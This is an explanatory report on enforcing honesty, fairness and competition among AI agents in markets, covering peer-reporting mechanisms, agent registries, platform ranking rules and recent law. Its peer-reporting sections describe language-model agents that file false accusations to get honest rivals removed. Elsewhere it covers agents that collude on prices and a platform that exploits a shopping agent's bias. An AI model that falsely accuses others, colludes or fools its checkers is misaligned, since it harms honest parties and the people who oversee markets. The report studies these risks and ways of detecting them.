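If the true gap is at or above the limit, the two decisions differ in at least a share τ of pairs. The expected value of |Y₀ − Y₁| is then at least τ, so no stake makes the licence grow on average, and the provider can't expect to earn more than the fee it paid, however it bets. A provider that knows it is breaking the rule and wants to make money will therefore stay out. If the decisions differ less often than the limit, a provider that bets sensibly can expect its licence to reach the cap once there is enough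 evidence.

The drawback is that two decisions can differ by chance. Suppose a lender accepts 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, a true gap of 0.3. If the decisions are independent, they differ with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. The lender complies with a limit of 0.4, but a stake of 1 still shrinks its licence by an average of 2 per cent per pair. The same lender would appear to break any limit between 0.30 and 0.42, despite complying.

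A lender that accepts both groups at the same rate can do even worse. If it accepts half of each group, its decisions differ half the time, so it fails under any limit below 0.5. Singh and colleagues use a limit of 0.6 in their simulation, which would allow a lender to accept 10 per cent of one group and 69 per cent of the other. They acknowledge that some borderline firms that comply will stay out, and find that firms with a gap of 0.45 did take part.

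Their main theorem shows that a regulator can exclude every provider that breaks a rule while keeping every compliant one only if any random mixture of two forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. A limit on the gap between groups doesn't meet this condition. A lender could switch at random between two models that favour opposite groups equally heavily. Each model alone would break the limit, but the lender's overall acceptance rates would be the same for both groups.

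Larger samples would make the test much less harsh, but each bet would use more decisions. If the regulator compared acceptance rates in batches of 100 applicants from each group, each bet would use 200 decisions instead of two, and the measured gap would average about 0.30 for the first lender and 0.06 for the one with equal rates. Lenders over the limit still couldn't expect to profit, because the average measured gap is never smaller than the true one.

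The scheme also counts all applicants, not only deserving ones, so it doesn't test for Equal Opportunity.

### Applicants whose group nobody recorded

All of these fairness tests require the regulator to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many firms don't record ethnicity or disability, and the Lending Club data had no demographic information. A regulator could guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for one person in five in each, the lender that accepts 10 and 40 per cent appears to accept 16 and 34 per cent. The measured gap falls from 0.30 to 0.18, so the lender passes a test that allows a gap of up to 0.2.

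Applicants could instead report their group to a body that passes only totals to the regulator, although those who answer may not be typical of all applicants. Made-up applications, like those Kline and colleagues sent to large US companies, avoid this problem because the tester decides which group each applicant appears to belong to. These tests can show that an agent treats similar applications differently, but not how many real people it wrongly refuses.

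### Whose agent is it?

If one firm secretly owns both charger sellers, it sets both prices and the sellers don't need to collude. The regulator would be looking for an agreement between competitors when there is only one firm. Hidden ownership can make a market look far more competitive than it is. Xu and colleagues studied auctions in which bidders compete to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, and traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities raised a standard measure of market concentration by 247.5 per cent.

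One paper recommends that regulators count independent decision-makers, since lawful use of several identities can look the same as a conspiracy. Agents' independence depends on which model they use as well as who owns them. In the paper's experiment with 20 language models, bids from two agents built on the same model were slightly correlated (0.053), while bids from agents built on different models showed almost no correlation.

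Several proposals would make owners easier to trace. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* recommends a unique cryptographic identifier for each agent, alongside an identifier for its owner, because every agent from the same release may share a version number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each running copy should have its own lasting identifier. Firms would log every action, message and intermediate output under that identifier, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

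*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry would list each entity's owner and public keys. An agent would sign its credential with a private key, and the other party to a transaction could check the signature against the registry in milliseconds.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an identifier should also name a person who is legally responsible, because a regulator who knows only that an AI agent was involved doesn't know whom to fine. It describes Werbach's plan for tiered registration, modelled on company law, in which even the basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The EU's existing register probably misses most agents, because it covers only uses on the AI Act's high-risk list.

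According to *AI Identity* (2026), the United States had no federal legislation on AI identity as of April 2026, and no technical standard covered the whole process of an owner delegating to an agent and that agent delegating to others. Even with a working registry, a valid signature would prove only that an agent has access to a registered key. If a shell company registered the key, the regulator would still have to find out who owns the company.

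## Peer reporting and false accusations

An enforcer that can't inspect every message could let agents report each other. Rival sellers already read each other's listings, and they often know enough about the product to spot a false claim. The enforcer then only has to check the reported cases.

A seller profits when the enforcer removes a rival, guilty or not. Suppose two honest sellers each earn 3 per round, and either would earn 6 without the other. A successful report against a lying rival raises an honest seller's profit from 0 to 6 per round, but a successful false report against an honest rival also raises it, from 3 to 6. With ten rounds left, that false report adds 30 to the accuser's profit. False reports are worth trying even if the enforcer rejects most of them, unless a rejected report costs the accuser something.

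Human sellers already use false reports against competitors. Amazon has sued people it accuses of using invalid trademarks to get into its brand-protection programme and then filing false infringement notices against honest sellers of the same products. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* describes a lawsuit against people who opened dozens of accounts and sent thousands of bogus copyright claims about their competitors. Google says the claims led to the removal of more than 100,000 businesses' websites.

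### Three simulated markets

Ye and Steinhardt tested whether language-model agents would misuse reports in the same way. Their simulations lasted up to 15 rounds and covered three settings, each with its own written norms:

- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each wrote a post every round to promote a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite.
- In the chatbot market, 16 to 64 agents competed in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's policies.
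- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that started with 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 a round, the remaining fish bred, and the fishery collapsed if fewer than 100 were left. The norms came from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. In one version, both kinds were copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B, fine-tuned on good or bad advice and code unrelated to marketing or fishing. Three other versions used prompts instead of fine-tuning. One prompt told the bad agents to win at all costs, another added a hint about getting rivals removed, and the third explicitly told them to use reports to get rivals removed.

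All agents were told to report violations and that the platform might ban the agents they reported. A banned agent earned nothing from then on. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken the norms, so the researchers could separate accurate reports from false ones.

### False reports without training

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot markets, the agents fine-tuned on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, although their training had nothing to do with reporting. The platform ended up removing good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One agent planned to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

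Some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate, because GPT-5 mini missed 20 to 24 per cent of the violators that the more expensive judge found. But these misses also affect reports from good agents, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The pattern also appeared with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. However, the rate of false reports did not clearly rise or fall with the number of competitors. In the marketing simulation, removing one of 16 agents raises the others' average score from 4 votes to about 4.27, while removing one of 64 raises it only from 1 to about 1.02. An agent that weighed this benefit would put less effort into removing rivals in the larger market. The agents may therefore have attacked rivals out of a general habit, without calculating the benefit of each attack.

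In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. The lake's stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, so an agent that catches 100 takes nearly half of the group's sustainable catch. Even a selfish agent gains more by removing the agent catching 100 than by removing one that catches ten. In the other two markets, removing an honest competitor is as useful as removing a dishonest one.

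This explanation is plausible, but the agents could see exactly how many fish each other agent had caught, which made violators easier to identify than in the other markets. Self-interest also didn't keep the prompted agents accurate. Those told only to win at all costs made so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

If a platform removes an agent whenever it is reported, any agent can ban a rival by accusing it. The simplest fix is to have a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the accuser's stated reason, and to remove the agent only if the model confirms a violation. This stops many false reports, but the platform has to check every report, and an agent whose report fails can try again in the next round without penalty.

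A third mechanism removes the accuser if a check does not confirm the accusation. This makes false reports risky, whether they are deliberate or honest mistakes. An agent can even be removed for an accurate report if the checking model makes an error.

The fourth mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call RepVote, gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check when the score reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one false report its reputation falls to one half and it can no longer do so alone.

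Judging reports by the reporter's reputation reduces the number of checks needed and limits the influence of habitual liars, but an agent can offset its false reports with accurate ones. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation stays at two thirds.

The fifth mechanism, EscRepVote, makes each false report cost more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

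Under the escalating rule with the penalty factor k set to 3, an agent's first false report adds 3 to the denominator of its reputation, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of 3/6, or 0.50, under the simple rule and 3/13, or about 0.23, under the escalating rule. Two agents with this record are enough to trigger a check under the simple rule, but the escalating rule requires three. To have a reputation of two thirds despite ten false reports, an agent needs 20 valid reports under the simple rule and 330 under the escalating rule.

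The escalating rule would eventually silence honest agents too. Suppose an agent files only accurate reports, but the checker wrongly rejects one in 20. The agent's reputation falls to about 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200, and continues to fall. The simulations were probably too short for this to matter much. A platform could ignore old rejections, but this would also help liars.

Under both reputation rules, an agent that makes false reports loses influence, but the platform removes it only if other agents report it for breaking a norm.

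### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed agents that had violated the norms while sparing agents that had followed them. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The 12 settings pair each of the three markets with each of the four kinds of bad agent. The first three columns of scores below are for the fine-tuned agents, and the last two cover all 12 settings.

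| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score | Times first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 11 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. Removing false reporters worked best in five settings, all with agents prompted to abuse the reports, because those agents lied often enough to be detected. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot market, it was worse than removing agents at random. The escalating rule worked best in only four settings, but it is the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. In eight of the 12 settings, it also used less computing for checks than checking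 every report did.

Small differences in these scores mean little. In the marketing simulation, the escalating rule averaged 2.76 over eight random starting points in the main test and 3.40 over four in a follow-up.

The scores also measure who gets removed, not whether the remaining agents behave better. The agents never saw their own reputations or learned which reports the platform had confirmed, so the reputation rules could filter out false reports but were unlikely to deter them. Telling agents about the rule may not be enough either. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a reputation penalty on language-model sellers that invented product claims. The sellers began dropping unsupported claims to protect their sales when they were given an added step to reflect on their losses, but not when the prompt just stated the rule.

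Real markets would be harder to police in several ways. The simulated agents were either good or bad throughout, whereas a real firm might be honest until sales fall. A clever agent might also write posts or accusations to fool the small checking model, a possibility Ye and Steinhardt did not test. No new agents could join the simulation. Removal was also the only sanction, which maximizes the gain from a successful false report. If sanctions rose gradually from warnings to fines to suspension, one false report would do a rival less harm.

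Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could sometimes require an agent to review another agent chosen at random. This seems promising, because an agent that can't choose whom to review has fewer chances to attack a particular rival.

### Deposits and rewards

Losing a deposit would be a less severe punishment for false reports than removal. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes deposits for robots and other physical agents that might collude. An agent pays a deposit when it files a report and gets it back, with a reward, only if the report is valid.

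In the seller example, suppose the checker wrongly confirms one false report in ten. Since removing the rival is worth 30, a false report gains the accuser 3 on average, and a deposit above about 3.3 makes it unprofitable. The deposit would have to be larger if successful reports earned a reward or if the checker were less accurate.

*Breaking the Secret* proposes rewarding agents that report collusion, because collusion is hard to see from outside and the agents involved have the best evidence. But an agent could collude, keep the profits and then collect the reward for reporting its partners. To discourage reporting, colluding agents could also make each other put up money that anyone who reports the group would lose.

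*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* similarly concludes that rewards for reporting fraud have to be balanced with penalties for false reports, and that courts have to be accurate enough to tell true reports from false ones. Fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several US reward programmes. That is less reassuring for markets where agents report their rivals, because a rival may take over the reported agent's customers, which an employee who reports a firm doesn't usually do.

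### Coming back under a new name

An agent that loses its place or its reputation may be able to return under another name. Under the escalating rule, a false accuser with a reputation of 0.23 would go back to 0.67 by doing so. For a seller that can return, removal works as a fine equal to the cost of coming back. If the enforcer catches one lie in four, that cost must exceed 8, the seller's average gain before each removal, to deter lying.

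*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models players who meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma and can see each partner's record under its current name. Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by taking one and appearing to be a newcomer.

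One solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players at first. Anyone who takes a new name must then go through this treatment again, so players have a reason to protect the name they have. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large group can achieve much more cooperation than this system does. Honest newcomers are therefore treated badly because cheats can pretend to be new. On a platform for AI agents, the dues might be a low starting reputation, which would also make it harder for honest new sellers to get their reports checked.

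An entry fee would let established players trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out those who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person one permanent pseudonym per market, which needn't reveal who they are. A registry of agent identifiers could work similarly if firms couldn't get more identifiers by setting up shell companies.

### Paying monitors from service fees

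Fines are an unreliable way to pay for monitoring because they are hard to collect from agents that can leave and rejoin. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme that pays for monitoring through fees for using the service. An agent pays one token to submit a post. It can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts before they appear, but only when it finds a violation. If a share b of posts break the rules, the reward is 1/b tokens. For example, when one post in five breaks the rules, a monitor gets 5 tokens for each violation it finds. It therefore earns an average of one token per check, enough to submit one post.

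The tokens circulate among the agents, so the platform doesn't have to fund the rewards. An agent that posts gives its token to another agent chosen at random, and when a monitor finds a violation, a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens provides the reward. New agents start with no tokens, so a firm that spends all its tokens and leaves without doing any monitoring can't get more by rejoining under a new name.

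This scheme can catch all accidental violations, because agents that are short of tokens volunteer to monitor and someone checks every post. Perfect enforcement is impossible when violations are deliberate. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would break the rules and monitors would earn nothing. They would then stop checking, and agents would again benefit from breaking the rules.

The platform can still keep deliberate violations rare by adjusting how many posts it has checked:

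share checked = 1 − β\*/(βκ)

Here β\* is the violation rate the platform will tolerate, β is the actual rate, and κ is the profit from a violation divided by the profit from obeying. If a false claim earns a seller 5 and an honest one earns 3, κ is 5/3. Suppose the platform tolerates violations in 2 per cent of posts and, at that rate, has monitors check 40 per cent of posts. A false claim then earns 3 on average, the same as an honest one, because the seller gets nothing if a monitor blocks it. If the violation rate rises to 4 per cent, the platform increases checks to 70 per cent of posts. A false claim then earns only 1.5 on average, so sellers have a reason to stop.

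False accusations are less of a problem here than when agents choose whom to report. The platform picks a monitor at random from the volunteers, and the monitor earns nothing unless it can prove a violation. Even a successful accusation blocks only one post. Monitors might approve posts by their allies, but the platform can have several monitors check the same post.

The theory assumes a large number of agents. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the prediction. With 100, the deviation was about ten times as large, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable. The scheme therefore suits a large marketplace better than a market with two sellers.

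Peer reporting depends on proof that anyone can check quickly. A monitor can show that a post contains a copyrighted image, but it can't easily prove that the phrase "high-quality materials" is misleading. For norms that depend on judgement, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combines tokens with peer prediction, which rewards reviewers according to how their judgements relate to those of other reviewers. Agreement between language models may be weak evidence that a judgement is right, because different models often make the same mistakes.

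## Platforms and public regulators as enforcers

A marketplace already holds most of the evidence that a regulator would have to ask for. It stores every listing, price and sale on its site, and it often carries the messages between sellers and buyers. It can also remove an agent or move its listings down the search results within seconds. In *Governing Bad Behavior by Users of Multi-Sided Platforms*, the economist David Evans uses the term "bouncer's right" for the power to shut someone out of part or all of a platform. He thinks such private control is likely to be more efficient than public law.

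Public regulators act more slowly than platforms. The US Department of Justice took from August 2024 to November 2025 to reach a settlement with RealPage over its rent-setting software. But regulators can demand a supplier's invoices, fine a firm that has already left a marketplace, and impose rules on every marketplace at once.

### Why a platform might leave a liar alone

Platforms have a private incentive to police their users, since fraud drives other people away. Evans points out that platforms already have rules, monitoring and penalties, but that this incentive may not be strong enough.

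Suppose a marketplace takes a 10 per cent commission, and a false claim sells a $10 charger to someone who would otherwise have bought nothing. The marketplace earns $1. If one in 20 deceived buyers leaves for good, and each buyer who leaves would have brought in $15 of future commission, the marketplace loses an average of 75 cents per sale. It therefore gains 25 cents per sale by leaving the seller alone, however much the buyers lose. Its interests are closer to the buyers' if an honest seller on the same site would otherwise have made the sale, because the marketplace would have earned the commission anyway.

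According to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), platforms almost entirely escape liability for the harm that bad actors do through them, partly because courts and legislators assumed market incentives were sufficient. The economic model in *Holding Platforms Liable* suggests these incentives are too weak for harms such as the misuse of personal data, where a platform that faces no liability removes too few harmful firms. If those firms could pay in full for the damage, holding them liable would be enough. A small seller that closes its account and disappears won't pay, which strengthens the case for holding the platform liable.

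How a platform earns money also affects which rules it prefers. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, shows that the type of fee a platform charges can lead it to encourage too little or too much competition among sellers.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A platform is well placed to curb high prices because it can see every price and decides which products buyers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied two rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices.

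Under the simple rule, price-directed prominence, buyers see only the cheapest products. This works if sellers compete, but a cartel can survive it. If two sellers both charge $10, the platform picks one at random each day, so each still gets half the profit. Buyers pay nearly the same and have fewer products to choose from.

Under the dynamic rule, the cheapest seller gets the display slot and keeps it on later days as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

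To see why this breaks a cartel, take two sellers whose chargers cost them $4 each. They both charge $10, and 100 people a day buy whichever charger the platform displays. Each seller earns $300 a day on average. If one charges $9.99, it gets the display slot and earns $599 that day. If the margin is $3 and the seller lowers its price to $7 the next day, a rival can take the slot only by charging less than $4, which means selling at a loss. The seller can go on earning $300 a day, as much as it got from the cartel, and keep the extra $299 from the first day. Without the margin, the rival could have answered with a price war. Since both sellers want the slot, they bid the price down, and in theory it ends up at cost however patient they are.

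Johnson and colleagues tested the rules on sellers that used Q-learning. In the main simulations, two sellers with a cost of 1 chose among 15 prices until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 such runs. The figures below are from an earlier version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020). Buyers' surplus is what the products are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

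| | Distinct products | Similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 1.100 |
| Cartel price | 1.925 | 1.893 |
| Algorithms' price with no rule | 1.682 | 1.737 |
| Simple rule, change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule, change in buyers' surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule, change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule, change in buyers' surplus | +25% | +75% |

The simple rule hurt buyers when products were distinct, because losing the choice between them mattered more than the lower price. The dynamic rule helped buyers whether products were distinct or similar, but much less than the theory predicted. With similar products, a 15 per cent cut leaves the price at about 1.48, far above the competitive price of 1.10.

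The dynamic figures also come from the best settings the researchers tried, in which 96 or 99 per cent of shoppers saw only the slot holder's product. When the share reached 100 per cent, much of the benefit disappeared, because the seller without the slot sold nothing at almost every price and so had little to learn from. A platform would need to experiment to avoid such settings.

The result holds up reasonably well when the algorithms learn differently. With distinct products and 70 per cent of shoppers seeing one product, the dynamic rule raised buyers' surplus in 68 per cent of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, compared with 13 per cent for the simple rule. With three sellers, the figures were 98 per cent and zero. Buyers gained even more when the algorithms kept track of who held the slot, so a platform should tell sellers how its rule works.

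This is the best worked example of a platform acting as an enforcer, and no one has to prove an agreement. But the rule covers only prices, so it needs a separate check on product claims. Otherwise, a seller could win the slot by switching to cheaper parts without changing its product description. The sellers in the simulations also had nowhere else to sell.

### When steering pays the platform

Suppose buyers take 100 chargers a day at $10 and 120 at $8. A marketplace that charges $1 per sale earns $100 a day when the price is $10 and $120 when it is $8. If it takes 10 per cent of revenue instead, it earns $100 at the higher price and $96 at the lower one. Under that fee, a rule that lowers the price from $10 to $8 helps buyers but costs the marketplace $4 a day.

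Johnson and colleagues' *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) analyzes how the simple and dynamic rules affect a platform that takes a share of revenue and cares only about its own income. Both rules can lower that income when sellers' costs are close to zero, as with software and other digital goods. If costs are high enough, cartel prices are above the revenue-maximizing level, and the dynamic rule can raise the platform's income. The simple rule always lowers it when the sellers fully collude, because both prices and sales fall.

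A platform might accept less revenue from each shopper if low prices attracted more shoppers. In one simulation with similar products, the simple rule raised buyers' surplus by about 20 per cent. To break even, the platform would have needed 5.9 per cent more shoppers if it charged a commission on revenue, but only 0.6 per cent more if it charged a fee per sale. Under the dynamic rule with distinct products, it would have needed 2 per cent more shoppers for every 1 per cent gain in buyers' surplus to keep revenue level. A small marketplace trying to grow might attract enough new shoppers, but a dominant one probably wouldn't, because its customers are already there.

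A platform could also use a learning program to choose its display rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) trains the program to maximise buyers' surplus, but a commercial platform could give it a different goal.

### A platform and its sellers against the shopper

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform that learns to maximise its own income while an AI agent does the shopping. Six sellers offer products of different quality. The platform decides how heavily its ranking weighs quality against sellers' payments for prominence, and controls badges and decoy products. Sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to word their descriptions. All of them learn by Q-learning, without communicating.

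The shopping agent favours products near the top of the list, which the platform and sellers can exploit. Affonso based this bias on an earlier test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77 per cent of the time. Buyers' surplus averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers wrote plain descriptions. When the platform and sellers both learned, it fell by 37 per cent to 0.191, with a drop in all 100 runs. When people overruled half of the agent's choices, buyers' surplus still fell by 15 per cent.

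Whether persuasive descriptions did harm depended on the platform's ranking. When quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, sellers' efforts to persuade slightly helped buyers, because better sellers could afford more of them. When only payments counted, these efforts cut buyers' surplus by 69 per cent.

Affonso describes the joint harm as more than double what the platform and sellers would cause separately, but that comparison is doubtful. In the runs where only the platform learned, sellers paid nothing for prominence, and the platform's only income was a share of the winner's payment. The platform would have earned nothing whichever ranking it chose, so it had no reason to prefer one that hurt buyers.

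The size of the harm also depends heavily on the assumptions. The shopping agent is a formula that adds 1.3 points for the top position, while quality and price together make a difference of only about 0.15. Shoppers never leave, and the platform earns no commission on ordinary sales, so it has no incentive to rank products well. An agent that ignored position would remove most of the problem, and newer models may be less biased than those Affonso used.

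Even so, a platform should not be the only judge of its own ranking. An outside tester could show a shopping agent the same products in different orders and see whether its choices change. Affonso suggests certifying agents for this kind of robustness, making platforms liable for designs that exploit agents, and stopping one company from controlling the marketplace, the ranking and the shopping agent together.

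### The law in late 2026

Competition law would be hard to apply to Affonso's case because the platform and sellers have made no agreement. The main rules that apply to competing agents each bind a person or company, and they differ in the evidence they require.

| Rule or case | Whom it binds | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law, as in RealPage | Competing firms and the software vendor | An agreement that restrains competition |
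| California's Assembly Bill 325 | Firms that use or supply shared pricing software | An agreement, or pressure on another firm to adopt the software's price |
| New York's pricing disclosure law | The seller | A price set with a shopper's personal data, and no notice |
| EU competition law, as in Eturas | Firms that share a platform | That they knew of a common restriction and didn't object |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | Missing seller identity checks or ranking explanations |
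| EU AI Act | The developer and the firm using a high-risk system | Failures in testing, records or oversight |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The person who accesses a computer | Intentional access without permission, information obtained, and a loss of at least $5,000 in a year |

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs in the RealPage litigation allege that the shared software's recommendations pushed rents at least 5 per cent above the market rate. If that is right, the software acted as a cartel's mediator. Under the November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor and to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. The settlement therefore restricts the software's inputs, which a monitor can check more easily than whether a rent is too high.

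California's law, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to start such a case. A plaintiff must present facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to rule out at the outset that the firms acted independently. The law wouldn't cover two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high, because the sellers share no software and have made no agreement.

Firms can be found to have colluded on little evidence of an agreement. In the Eturas case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system capped discounts at 3 per cent and notified the travel agencies through the system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the cap and didn't object could be part of a concerted practice. If only a firm's AI agent had read such a notice, a court would have to decide whether the firm counts as having known about it.

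New York's rule requires much less. A seller must tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and the state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. An investigator could request the same product from accounts with different histories and look for the notice. But the seller may still charge the higher price, and the notice is of little use to a shopper whose agent doesn't pass it on.

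The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what an enforcer of honesty needs. Marketplaces must collect sellers' identity details before letting them trade, and must explain the main factors in their rankings. Its companion, the Digital Markets Act, bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. The AI Act classifies assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary retail pricing, so it affects the lenders far more than the charger sellers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses.

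### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Platforms can shut out a seller by closing its account, but they have had more trouble with agents that shop for buyers. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things, and it didn't identify itself. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

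A district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions, so it was probably the user who accessed Amazon. The assistant couldn't itself break the law, because the statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool.

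The court left that ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 1 December a judge cut parts of Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). Since the August ruling depended on which computer contacted Amazon, a court might rule differently on an agent that visits a site from its developer's own servers.

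Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable for an enforcer, which can't ban an agent it doesn't recognise. The demand also suits Amazon's business, which includes its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), agents that reach outside sellers give buyers better options but divert purchases that would have earned the platform commission. If a platform could exclude every outside agent, its shoppers would have to rely on the platform's own assistant, even though the platform also sells the rankings.

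The ruling doesn't settle who is liable when a shopping agent misleads its user or breaks a site's rules. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. It advises developers to have agents show a site's terms to the user and log the user's consent.

### Regulators for hire

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a system between a platform's rules and direct government control. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and licenses private regulators. Every firm in the market must hire one. The regulators compete to find good methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and the government audits their results. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn their aims into technical requirements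 fast enough, while industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters can't remove.

Firms may choose the laxest regulator. In the two-seller market, a fine of 8 removes the gain from lying if the regulator catches one lie in four. If the regulator catches only one in ten, the same fine leaves a lying seller 1.2 better off per round, so the seller would pay up to 1.2 more per round for the laxer regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

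The government can counter this by measuring results itself. It would need about 600 random test purchases from each private regulator's clients to usually distinguish a 4 per cent rate of false claims from a 2 per cent target. That number doesn't grow with the number of sellers, which is the scheme's main advantage. The threat of losing its licence must then outweigh what a private regulator earns by being lenient.

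Regulatory capture is harder to measure. A private regulator that gets half its income from one large marketplace will hesitate to penalize it, and a few licensed regulators could lobby the agency that audits them. Clark's employer, Anthropic, is an AI developer that such rules might cover. The government could assign regulators to firms at random, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete, and Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods.

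The scheme is better suited to enforcing honesty than to ensuring equal treatment or preventing collusion. If two lenders hire different regulators, neither regulator can see whether the lenders refuse the same people, so the government would have to pool the records. To detect collusion, price audits would likewise have to cover every seller, whichever regulator each one hired.

### Sellers who move to a laxer platform

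Suppose a strict marketplace bans false claims and seller B moves its agent to a lax one, while seller A stays and remains honest. If buyers compare listings from both sites and trust them equally, B earns 5 by lying, instead of the 3 it would have earned by staying. If a share s of buyers avoid the lax site, B earns 5(1 − s), so it earns more by moving only if fewer than two fifths of buyers avoid that site. A shopping agent that searches both sites makes moving more profitable if it treats their claims alike, and less profitable if it checks how each site enforces its rules.

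Buyers sometimes reward a strict platform. In *Platform as a Rule Maker*, Jia, Jin and Wagman studied two Airbnb cancellation rules that favoured guests, using listings on Airbnb and its competitor VRBO in ten US cities. The rules moved both hosts and guests to or from Airbnb, depending on local competition between the platforms. Competition sometimes weakened a rule's effect and sometimes strengthened it, so users' ability to leave doesn't always undermine strict rules.

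Sellers leaving a platform is probably least of a threat to rules about price. A seller that leaves a steering platform to charge more has to find buyers who will pay more, and buyers can easily compare prices. False claims are harder for them to see, and unequal treatment is harder still. An applicant rejected by two lenders can't know that the lenders' mistakes overlap more for one group than another, and so can't favour a platform that prevents it.

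A strict platform that loses sellers may relax its rules for everyone, or only for the big sellers it most wants to keep. *The Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Platform Governance* (Gawer and Harracá) links uneven enforcement on Amazon's marketplace to lost trust and the spread of misconduct among sellers.

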